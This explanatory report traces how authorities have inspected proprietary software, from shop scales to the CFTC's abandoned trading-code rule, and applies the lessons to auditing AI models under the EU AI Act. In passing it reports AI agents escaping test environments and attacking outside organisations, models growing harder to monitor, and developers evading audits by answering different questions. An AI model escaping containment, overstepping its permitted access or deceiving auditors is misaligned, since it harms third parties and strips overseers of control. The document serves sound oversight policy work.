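# How regulators have inspected proprietary software, and what that teaches about auditing AI models

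## What software inspection involves and how an AI model differs from ordinary code

In a software inspection, a public authority, or someone acting for it, examines a computer program to find out whether the product containing it complies with the law. Most such programs are proprietary, meaning that a company owns them and keeps their source code secret. Authorities and courts have still tried to inspect the software in cars, slot machines, voting machines, medical devices, aircraft and trading systems, with mixed results. Governments now face a similar problem with AI models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. The older cases are useful but limited precedents, because very little of what an AI model does is written in source code.

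### From source code to a scale on a shop counter

A shop scale weighs fruit and works out the price. Its programmer writes source code, the program in a form that people can read. One line takes the signal from the weight sensor, another converts it to grams with a stored calibration factor, and another multiplies by the price per kilogram and rounds to the cent. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the scale's processor carries out. Engineers call a binary firmware when it is stored inside a device. An expert can still study a binary, but slowly, because the translation usually drops the programmer's comments and most of the names. The factory loads the binary into each scale, and a technician sets the calibration factor for that scale's sensor before the scale goes to a shop.

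An inspector can examine the software at any of these points. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body that harmonises the rules for scales, fuel pumps and meters, describes six examination methods in *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023). Three need only documents or a working instrument, while the other three need the source code and someone who knows programming languages.

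The examiner always begins with the developer's records. For the scale, these include a description of its functions and, if it has interfaces, a complete list of the commands it accepts and what each one does. The records show what the developer intended and where trouble is likely, but they are the developer's own account. Under the OIML rules, the manufacturer must also attest that the instrument has no hidden commands or functions, but the attestation gives the authority no evidence that this is true.

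Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with known answers. An examiner puts reference weights on the scale, enters prices and checks the rounding. This works well for known functions, but there can be too many possible inputs to try them all. A scale that weighs up to 15 kg in steps of 5 g and accepts prices from 0.01 to 99.99 has about 30 million combinations of weight and price, which a machine could perhaps work through. But if a dishonest programmer has added a secret command, entered with eight presses on a 16-key pad, that makes every later weighing 20 g too heavy, there are about 4.3 billion possible sequences to try. OIML acknowledges that trying commands at random will not, in general, uncover undocumented ones.

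Static analysis, the examination of a program without running it, can reveal undocumented commands as well as show how a reading is processed. In one form, the examiner finds where the raw sensor reading enters the source code, then follows it to the display by searching for every variable that stores the value and every routine that handles it. A text editor with a search function is enough. The same search, run from the keypad to the routine that interprets commands, shows whether the documented list of commands is complete, and would reveal a secret command. An examiner can also read the code line by line, though OIML expects this only as a spot check.

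Reading a program's code can miss errors and won't always show how the program will behave. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users. It was caused by a common programming error that went unnoticed for two years in code anyone was free to read. The best commercial tools for finding that type of error missed it because its structure differed slightly from what they looked for. A program may also behave differently depending on the time of day or the version of some other software it relies on, neither of which appears in its own code. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result, establishes that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Programmers can still prove things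 about particular programs, especially those written with proof in mind, as some aviation software is.

Reading code and testing it work better together, because an examiner who has read the code can see which inputs the program treats as special, and so which tests are worth running. Kroll and colleagues call testing guided by the code white-box testing, as opposed to black-box testing, where the examiner sees only inputs and outputs.

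If the scale passes, the authority certifies it, formally approving that version for use. The certificate lists the approved software versions and explains how to display the version on the scale. An inspector who later visits the shop doesn't need to repeat the examination but must check that the scale still runs the approved binary. A hash function helps with this check by turning a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different string, and with a good cryptographic hash, nobody can feasibly construct a second file that yields the same string.

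A scale's calibration factor may be stored outside the binary, where a hash of the binary does not cover it. If the factor is wrong, the scale gives wrong weights even though it runs the approved binary. WELMEC, the association of Europe's weights-and-measures authorities, works through a mock examination of a simple one-box instrument in *Examples of Software Examination* (2026). Users may change that instrument's parameters, so its design includes a log that records every change.

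Authorities decide how many of these steps to take based on the risk they see. WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026) sorts instruments into six classes. In class C, the default, the examiner studies the documents and may run some spot tests, and the installed binary must be identical to the approved one. The examiner normally reads source code only in the two highest classes. Limited skill may be part of the reason. Delak (2020), in *OIML*, a newsletter article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, noted that the people who test measuring instruments often lack the expertise to examine software in depth.

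### Why owners keep code secret and authorities ask for it

A competitor who obtains source code can copy years of work, and trade secret law protects the owner only while the code stays secret. Some secrecy also serves the public. Kroll and colleagues note that if the rules for choosing which tax returns to audit were published, tax cheats would adjust their returns to avoid an audit. Other programs process personal data that the program's owner may have no right to disclose.

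Authorities ask to inspect software because a product can behave well under test and badly in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did by using software that recognised emissions tests. People affected by a program also have reasons to want it inspected. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal argues that proprietary algorithms are hard to scrutinise in the very areas where they affect civil rights, and notes that courts have refused to give defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them.

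Neither side's argument settles how an inspection will turn out. Past inspections differ in so many ways that comparing them requires asking the same four questions of each:

- What secured access: a statute, a condition of a licence, a court order, or the company's consent?
- Who inspected, and with what? An agency's own engineers, a paid laboratory and an expert witness have different skills and loyalties. It also matters whether they had source code, a binary or only documents, and for how long.
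- What did the inspection catch?
- What did it miss, and how did the fault come to light later?

The last of these is the hardest to answer, since a fault that nobody has found leaves no record.

### The parts of an AI system

In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model of the same general kind as the one behind ChatGPT. Karpathy says the file contains the full algorithmic content of such a model, and that everything else is for efficiency. The program trains on a list of names by adjusting 4,192 numbers, which takes about a minute on a laptop, and then produces plausible new names.

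An inspector could read all 200 lines in a morning and understand exactly how the model learns, but would still not know which names it will produce. If the program were given a list of medicines instead of names, the same code would produce a generator of plausible medicine names. The two models would differ only in their 4,192 weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Commercial models have billions of them. Weights play the same role as the scale's calibration factor, but they control nearly all of the behaviour, and no single weight has a meaning that an inspector could look up. Kroll and colleagues pointed out a decade ago that source code shows the method of learning but not the rule that the machine learned.

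A commercial AI system has several parts that call for different kinds of inspection. The training code is ordinary source code, of which *microgpt* is a small example. The training data is the text, images or other material the model learned from. Searching it can reveal harmful or biased content but cannot show what the model learned from that content. Training produces the weights. When a company puts the model to use, it usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in plain language that the model receives before the user's message. The system also includes ordinary software around the model, including filters that block certain requests or answers, connections to tools such as a web browser, and logs. An inspector can read a system prompt in minutes and examine a filter with the methods that work for a scale, but those methods do not work for the weights.

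Weights-and-measures officials have already encountered this problem on a small scale. When an instrument contains a neural network whose parameters change in use, OIML, the international weights-and-measures body, requires the manufacturer to document the network's design, training process and training data. According to its rules, tests and static analysis can examine only a snapshot of such a component.

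Companies can also use the weakness of code review to argue for keeping inspectors out. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Google had a point about source code, but an inspector limited to inputs and outputs cannot examine the model's weights either.

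### What black-box and white-box access allow

That exchange comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, the paper that put the case for giving auditors deeper access. Its categories are still in general use:

| Access | What the inspector can reach | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches for inputs that cause harmful answers |
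| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Searches guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights and activations (the internal values that arise as the model processes an input) | Much more efficient attacks, study of what the model represents internally, further training |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision, and aiming tests at what the developer left untested |

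Some software-testing terms have changed meaning as they have been applied to AI models. White-box testing of ordinary software starts from the source code. For an AI model, white-box access means access to the weights and internal activity, while access to the source code is classed separately as outside-the-box. Grey-box is an even looser term. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the logs, system prompts and records of tool use that a business holds when it deploys another company's model. In the same paper, the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident.

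The first argument against relying on black-box access is that testers can miss a flaw in a model, just as they can miss a secret keypad command. The problem is far larger for a model because it accepts any text, so a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. Finally, an outsider cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter, and a refusal that comes from a filter disappears if someone removes it.

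Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show what white-box access adds. An auditor with black-box access can check whether a model slants its answers to suit conservative or liberal users by collecting conversations and looking for a slant. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two kinds of user. If it does not, that is much stronger evidence that the slant will not appear than finding none in the conversations. White-box access also permits fine-tuning, a short round of further training, which can bring back abilities that the developer had trained the model to suppress. However, the tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect, and the paper argues for using them more than it measures their benefit.

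In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the effect of deeper access in three simulated audits. One audit estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. Deeper access barely helped, while more queries and a larger analysis program did. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already has. Another audit tried to detect a developer who reports the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. With outputs alone, the detector did no better than chance, however many queries it had, but it improved as the auditor saw more of the model's internals.

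The remaining audit tested whether a detector could identify lies told by four large language models. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating lies from honest replies. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, the detector scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer, 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing. But on kinds of lie absent from its training, even the detector with the most transcripts and internal access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The models in the first two audits were tiny, so the numbers will not transfer to commercial systems, but the results count equally against a blanket rule that more access makes a better audit and a rule that outputs are enough.

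Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside audits of the leading private models had relied on black-box access and a few documents. Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described deeper access as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Three outside researchers have since spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, theirs was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

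## Getting the legal right to see the code: the failed US rule for trading algorithms

The researchers investigated at OpenAI with the company's consent and on its terms. Consent is one of four routes by which an authority can obtain proprietary source code. An authority can also make access a condition of a licence or approval, demand the code in an investigation, or rely on a court order in a lawsuit. The routes differ in how much they burden the authority and how much the owner can contest before anyone reads the code.

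### Four routes to the code

A licence condition gives a regulator the firmest right of access to code. Where a gambling regulator approves a slot machine only after a laboratory has examined its software, a maker that withholds the code cannot sell the machine. The regulator does not need to suspect wrongdoing, but it must get the rule adopted, often against the industry's opposition, and find people to examine the software. Companies can oppose the rule in draft or challenge it in court, but once it stands, they have little choice but to comply or leave the market.

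The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US markets in futures and related contracts, has obtained trading firms' source code several times by subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. It must open an investigation before it can issue one. If the recipient refuses to comply, the agency must ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, according to the CFTC's *Enforcement Manual* (2019). The code's owner can then argue that the demand is too broad or that a legal privilege protects part of the material.

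In a lawsuit, a judge decides from the start whether the code must be disclosed. Defendants in New Jersey drunk-driving cases used the courts to get the code in the state's breath testers reviewed. The side that wants the code needs a case in progress, has to show that the code is relevant, and usually pays for its own experts. The owner can dispute the relevance and ask for a protective order, which sets who may see confidential evidence, where, and for what use.

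Getting access by consent takes an authority the least effort, and companies often consent when they know that a subpoena could follow. But a company that consents can still narrow the questions, withhold documents or end the arrangement without a legal challenge.

Between 2015 and 2020 the CFTC tried to adopt a rule that would let its staff see trading code as part of ordinary supervision. The attempt failed after a dispute in which both sides explained their reasons at length.

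### The 2015 proposal

A futures contract fixes a price today for something to be delivered or settled later. Farmers use futures to lock in the price of a crop, and traders buy and sell them for profit. Traders once did this by shouting on an exchange floor, but by 2014 more than 95% of futures trading on US exchanges was electronic. In some kinds of futures that year, automated trading systems, which are programs that generate or manage orders, were on at least one side of almost 80% of the volume.

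These programs can fail quickly and expensively. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost and recovered 1,000 points within 20 minutes. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, concluded that a program executing one large sell order in a stressed market can set off extreme price movements, especially if it sells regardless of price. In 2012, a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

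The CFTC responded with *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), a draft rule that its commissioners approved unanimously. Most of it dealt with risk controls, such as limits that stop a faulty program from flooding an exchange with orders. It would also have required many firms that traded only with their own money to register with the CFTC. Registration alone would have let the agency inspect much of their paperwork without a subpoena. The National Law Review pointed out that this would have included documents on trading strategy.

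The trouble came from a requirement that each covered firm keep a "source code repository", with copies of all the code it used in live trading and a record of who made each material change, when and why. The repository would have come under Regulation 1.31, the CFTC's general rule on business records. According to a legal commentary on LexBlog, this meant the code would be open to any representative of the CFTC or the Department of Justice, and the firm would have to produce it promptly on request. Access would not have required a vote by the commissioners or the involvement of a judge.

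The CFTC received 54 comment letters, and another 19 after its staff held a public discussion in June 2016. Many objected to the registration requirement or to having risk controls at three levels. Opinion on source code was more divided than later accounts suggest. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a revised proposal that summarised the letters, quoted Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, as calling the code provisions the most important part of the rule. Two trade bodies for investment funds accepted that firms should preserve their code. But most of the industry would not accept access without a subpoena. Firms described their code as their most valuable property and feared that hackers would steal it from government servers.

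Other commenters doubted that the CFTC would learn much from the code. Several said that its staff could not understand it, and several said that code alone would not show why a trade had gone wrong. At the June discussion, the trading firm KCG said that it investigated such problems by first checking the log files, which record what a system has done, to see whether the cause was bad incoming data, the algorithm or a misfiring control. It might bring in a developer to go through the code only after that. Optiver, another trading firm, said the trigger for an order could be a person, market data, a changed setting or the source code.

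### The special call

The 2016 revision addressed several of these points. The CFTC said some commenters had misread the first version, which had never required firms to send in their code regularly or store it centrally. It dropped the word "repository" and took trading code out of Regulation 1.31. Instead, firms would have to keep, for five years, their source code, any record of changes to it, and any log files their systems produced in the ordinary course of business. The new definition of source code included configuration files, trading parameters and logic built into chips, so it covered many of the settings that could explain a program's behaviour.

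Staff could have obtained these records by subpoena or by a "special call". The special call was meant for the routine market surveillance done by the CFTC's Division of Market Oversight. A majority of the commissioners would have had to approve each one. The revision also limited the rule to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average over six months. The CFTC expected the rule to cover about 120 firms, some 70 of them already registered.

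| | Subpoena (existing route) | 2015 proposal | 2016 special call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Investigating possible violations | Inspecting required records | Surveillance, such as tracing the cause of a disruption |
| Approval | Commissioners authorise named staff, once per investigation | None needed | Commissioners approve each call |
| Owner's chance to contest | In court, before handing over the code | None provided beforehand | None provided beforehand |

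In November 2016 the commissioners voted two to one to publish the revision for comment. The FIA, the futures industry's trade body, called the code provision the revision's most contentious part and said it still had concerns (FIA, 2016).

### The case for access without a subpoena

Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, made the fullest case for the rule at the CFTC's *Open Meeting of the Commission to Consider a Supplemental Proposal* (2016). He argued that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines", and compared two traders whose activity looks odd but may be lawful. One trades by hand, and the evidence of what he was doing is in his emails, phone calls and trading logs. If he is registered, surveillance staff can call him and ask for his records without a vote or subpoena. The other uses a program to carry out the same strategy. Staff can question her and study the market data,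 but if they still have doubts, they cannot count on seeing the code, the one record that would settle them.

He also wanted to keep surveillance separate from enforcement. A subpoena comes with an investigation into possible violations, and many firms dislike receiving one because it suggests wrongdoing. But a program can disrupt a market without breaking any rule, and the supervisor still needs to know what happened. Better Markets argued in its letter that without the code, regulators had the "impossible task" of reconstructing a manipulative algorithm from market data.

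Another reason for the rule, and perhaps the best one, was to preserve the code. Trading firms change their code all the time, and if no one keeps the version that was running during a disruption, regulators can't inspect it later, whatever their legal powers. Massad saw preservation as the rule's first aim.

Massad predicted a plausible need for source code, but his case was weak on examples. He did not describe any disruption that surveillance staff had failed to explain because they could not see the code. Vincent McGonagle, who headed the Division of Market Oversight, told the meeting that his staff had never asked for source code. Only enforcement staff had obtained it, by subpoena.

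### Giancarlo's objections

Giancarlo (2016) cast the vote against the draft rule and gave his reasons in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*. He accepted that the CFTC could examine trading code, since it already did, but he objected that the special call gave the code's owner no say. An owner can dispute the scope, timing and manner of a subpoena before handing anything over, whereas requiring the commissioners to vote on a special call puts a procedural burden on the agency but gives the owner no rights. He added that nothing in the draft stopped surveillance staff from passing the code to their enforcement colleagues, who could then do without subpoenas.

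Massad replied that inspecting the code would not take it from the firm, which could go on trading with it. Giancarlo answered that records of past trades are very different from a program that determines future ones. Massad responded that inspectors would be looking at what the code had done in the past. Massad's point holds for a version the firm has since replaced. But staff looking into last week's disruption would probably be reading code that was still in use, and a leak of that code could do real damage.

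Giancarlo and Massad gave different evidence about how likely a leak was. Giancarlo pointed to the theft of 21.5 million records from the government's personnel office, including his own and his family's, and to a former official at a banking regulator who had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives and could not find the drives. He also wrote that the CFTC's existing special calls, which it used for other information, had led to accidental disclosures, though he gave no details. Massad said that the CFTC had obtained source code many times in enforcement cases without a breach, and that staff who disclosed trade secrets faced criminal penalties. Only Massad's evidence concerned the CFTC's handling of source code, but it came from enforcement cases, and surveillance might have brought in code from more firms.

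Giancarlo also warned that the SEC would copy the rule, that other American agencies would then ask for the code in iPhones and driverless cars, and that foreign governments would follow. At the time, the United States was opposing a Chinese attempt to obtain the source code of American technology companies. China had made that attempt before the CFTC published its first draft, so it did not need an American example, but the rule would have made the American objection harder to defend.

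His point about vendors was more practical. Many trading firms license some or all of their software from vendors and never see the source code. Under the 2016 revision, such a firm could meet the testing requirements by getting a certificate from the vendor and checking that it was accurate. But if the CFTC asked for the code, the firm would have to produce it. Vendors had already said they would not hand it over, so a firm could have broken the rule because its vendor refused. The CFTC never resolved this problem. A business that builds a product on another company's AI model would face the same problem if a regulator asked it for the weights.

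### Was a subpoena just as fast?

Giancarlo argued that the special call was unnecessary as well as unfair. Both procedures required a majority vote of the commissioners, he wrote, so neither was faster. But *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the special call as a way to streamline access to code. Nobody at the November meeting gave figures for how long either procedure took, but the procedures themselves can be compared.

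*Rules Relating to Investigations* (1976), a part of the Code of Federal Regulations that is still in force, sets out how a CFTC subpoena works. The commissioners issue an order that describes the scope of an investigation and names the staff who may issue subpoenas in it. Those staff can then send repeated subpoenas without a further vote, whereas a special call would have needed a new vote each time. A first request to a cooperative firm therefore takes about the same number of steps by either route, but later requests in the same investigation are quicker by subpoena.

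If a firm resists a subpoena for its code, the CFTC must ask a federal court to enforce it, and the firm can keep the code while the judge decides. A firm could also have refused a special call, and Massad acknowledged that the agency may have to go to court when a trader withholds ordinary records. But failing to produce required records is itself a violation, so the firm would have been in breach from the day it refused.

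Giancarlo was therefore right about the CFTC's internal steps but wrong about contested demands. It follows from his own main argument that a procedure will sometimes be slower if it lets the owner dispute the timing of a demand before a judge. The subpoena rules are also written for investigations into violations, so they fit poorly when staff want to understand a disruption and do not suspect anyone of wrongdoing. McGonagle told the meeting it was an open question whether his surveillance staff could already demand code under the existing rules on records.

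### Safeguards that neither side wrote into the rule

Giancarlo suggested protections that might have answered part of his objection. The CFTC could promise to review code only on the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and to return it afterward. At the meeting he also mentioned destroying the copies and limiting who had access. McGonagle agreed that additional restrictions could make sense.

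The explanatory part of the 2016 revision mentioned on-site inspection and computers without a network connection as options for the CFTC, but the text of the rule required neither. Massad preferred to decide case by case, because a firm that hosts inspectors can probably see which parts of the code they open and work out what they are looking for. An offline computer in the regulator's own office avoids that problem, but the code then leaves the owner's building. Courts have had to make similar choices about the rooms where experts read source code during lawsuits.

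These safeguards would not have resolved the complaint about due process, since an owner would still have had no judge to turn to. But they would have made the argument about leaks much weaker while placing little burden on the CFTC.

### Withdrawal in 2020

The revision drew 27 more comment letters, and the CFTC never adopted it. In June 2020, with none of the commissioners from the 2016 vote still in office, the agency withdrew both proposals by three votes to two. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC also said it would not pursue rules that compelled firms to disclose source code without a subpoena. One member of the majority, Brian Quintenz, called the earlier plan probably unconstitutional. No court has decided that question, because the rule never took effect.

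Neither dissenter defended access to code. Rostin Behnam argued for the risk controls, citing an episode in autumn 2019 when the data generated by activity in one futures market reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange raised penalties and cut off repeat offenders, but Behnam thought that limits on messages could have prevented it. Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far" but objected to discarding the rest. The CFTC replaced the proposal with three short principles for exchanges, which it proposed at the same time and adopted later that year. They require exchanges to guard against disruptions and report significant ones to the CFTC, and they do not mention source code.

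The failed rule would have required firms to preserve their code as well as let regulators inspect it, and parts of the industry had been willing to accept the duty to preserve. Regulators can still subpoena any code a firm has kept. But if the firm has overwritten the version that was running on the day in question, and no other recordkeeping rule required it to keep a copy, regulators cannot inspect that version. The CFTC might have saved the preservation duty by proposing it separately.

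Some members of Congress wanted to write the subpoena requirement into law. A 2017 House bill, the Protection of Source Code Act (H.R. 3948), would have barred the SEC from compelling anyone to produce trading code without first issuing a subpoena. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

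## The legal powers to inspect AI models in 2026

The CFTC gave up its plan to see trading code without a subpoena, but the European Union has since gained a broader power over AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a model's weights and source code without first going to a judge. By early December, it was not known to have used this power. American authorities still depend mostly on what companies report or agree to show.

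### When the EU may evaluate a model

The power to evaluate general-purpose models comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. These models can do many kinds of task, and other businesses build products on them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, can open an evaluation for either of two reasons.

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider, the company behind it, is complying with the Act. It must first request documents and information under Article 91, and can evaluate the model only if what it receives is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. It does not need to request documents first for this purpose. The Act mentions a formal alert from a panel of independent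 scientists as a typical trigger, but does not require one. In both cases, the Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It does not need to suspect a violation, so it can examine a model simply to understand a risk, much as the CFTC's surveillance staff would have done with trading programs.

Before demanding access, the Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its testing and safeguards. The demand must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine for refusing access as 1%, but the Act contains no such lower tier.

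The Commission must hear the provider before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can also ask the EU courts to annul the demand for access, but the demand stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. The provider may therefore have to give access before the court rules, whereas a trading firm that resists a CFTC subpoena can keep its code until a judge decides.

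### What the Commission can demand to see

Article 92 mentions only access through APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted in July. Each access decision must specify the technical means and tools, the components that the provider has to open, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum speeds. Without them, a provider could formally comply through a connection too slow for the hundreds of thousands of queries that an evaluator may need to send.

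The regulation names these forms of access:

- an API, which on its own gives black-box access
- "internal access", a term the regulation does not define
- the source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model, meaning the computers and software it runs on
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is interacting with it.

Access may also include everything the provider's employees can reach. The provider must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

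The list doesn't mention training data or versions of a model without its safety measures. The Commission would probably have to ask for training data under Article 91 or argue that an evaluation needs it. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) had asked for versions without safety measures on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. An evaluator who sees only the finished product may miss abilities that its safeguards hide. Employee-level access would include these versions wherever employees have them.

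Uuk welcomed the explicit mention of weights, partly because it makes long legal battles over access less likely. Such battles are still possible, because an implementing regulation cannot go further than the Act it implements, and a provider might argue that "technical means" of access let evaluators use a model but not copy its weights. The Commission would have to decide each time whether evaluators receive a copy or work on the provider's computers, since the regulation does not specify this.

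The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Uuk points out that a provider that watched the tests could adapt its model's behaviour to them, and the CFTC's chairman had a similar worry about firms that host inspectors. But logs also protect the owner, because security staff rely on them to notice when someone is copying the weights. The regulation allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission might therefore sensibly stop the provider from recording the evaluators' questions but leave its alarms for large file transfers running.

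### Who evaluates, and who reads the file

The Commission can carry out an evaluation with its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list, or turn directly to members of the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep business secrets confidential and maintain security procedures, which the Commission assesses before it appoints them. A provider can object to an expert, with reasons, but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information.

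Uuk considered the draft of these rules weak by the standards of other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for drug companies in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests from the past five. The final text added the declarations and the grounds for dismissal. But the Commission only has to take an expert's ties into account, and nothing in the regulation stops an expert from joining an AI company the day after an evaluation ends. Stricter rules would make evaluators harder to find. Uuk himself proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, because so few others are qualified.

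Article 8 of the regulation has much tighter rules on named persons, but they cover the people who read the Commission's file on behalf of a provider it is preparing to fine, not the evaluators. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the provider has a right to see the evidence, and the file may contain the secrets of the provider's competitors or customers. The provider itself receives the documents that the findings mention, with the secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economic advisers and technical experts can read the unredacted file, and the provider must give the Commission their names in advance.

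These people cannot be employees of the provider. They may not show the documents to anyone who has not signed the terms, and they may use them only for that case or related proceedings under the Act. If they go to work for the provider or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must report this and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the file on its own premises, and in exceptional cases it can withhold a document altogether.

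### Has the Commission used the power?

So far the Commission has asked providers for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the Office.

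In October the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. It followed up in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

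A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg, for a report published on 4 December, that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not used Article 92 against either company by early December, and there is no public sign that it had used it against anyone else. Formal proceedings could open in December or January.

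ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was nevertheless testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. The Commission had sent only requests for information, so the companies presumably agreed to the tests. Relying on consent had its usual drawback of delay, as the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) shows.

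The AI Office has reasons to hold back from using its formal powers. The European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The Office is also short of staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Christoph also cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

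It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. Lawyers disagree on the question (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026; Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Stanciuc, the Act might apply because the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If it doesn't apply, the Commission might have to wait for a model's release before inspecting it, even if the model had already done damage.

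In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups urge the Commission to move faster and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, which somebody has to be able to check. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, agrees that access is necessary but doubts that it is enough, because providers still decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of such decisions so that the Office can see and compare them. She is right that an inspector needs a standard to inspect against, and AI models have none as exact as the legal margin of error for a weighing scale.

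### Source code of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate, narrower rule for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or run critical infrastructure. National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce it. Article 74 gives them full access to a system's documentation and the data sets used to train and test it, where they need these for their work. To see source code, they must make a reasoned request and show that the code is necessary for assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

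| | General-purpose models (Article 92) | High-risk systems (Article 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The Commission | National authorities |
| Conditions for seeing source code | Insufficient documents, or a systemic risk to investigate | Code is necessary, and other checks have failed or run out |
| Material that the rules name | Source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, whatever employees can reach | Documentation, data sets, source code |
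| Position in December 2026 | In force, with no known use | In force, but the main requirements do not yet apply |

Treating source code as the last resort makes sense for ordinary software, where it is both the most sensitive and the most informative material, but less sense for a system that has learned its behaviour. An authority that met both conditions would receive the training program and the surrounding software, but Article 74 does not mention the weights. The authority might get them under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, which also allow it to demand access to software embedded in a product, but whether weights count as such software is an open question.

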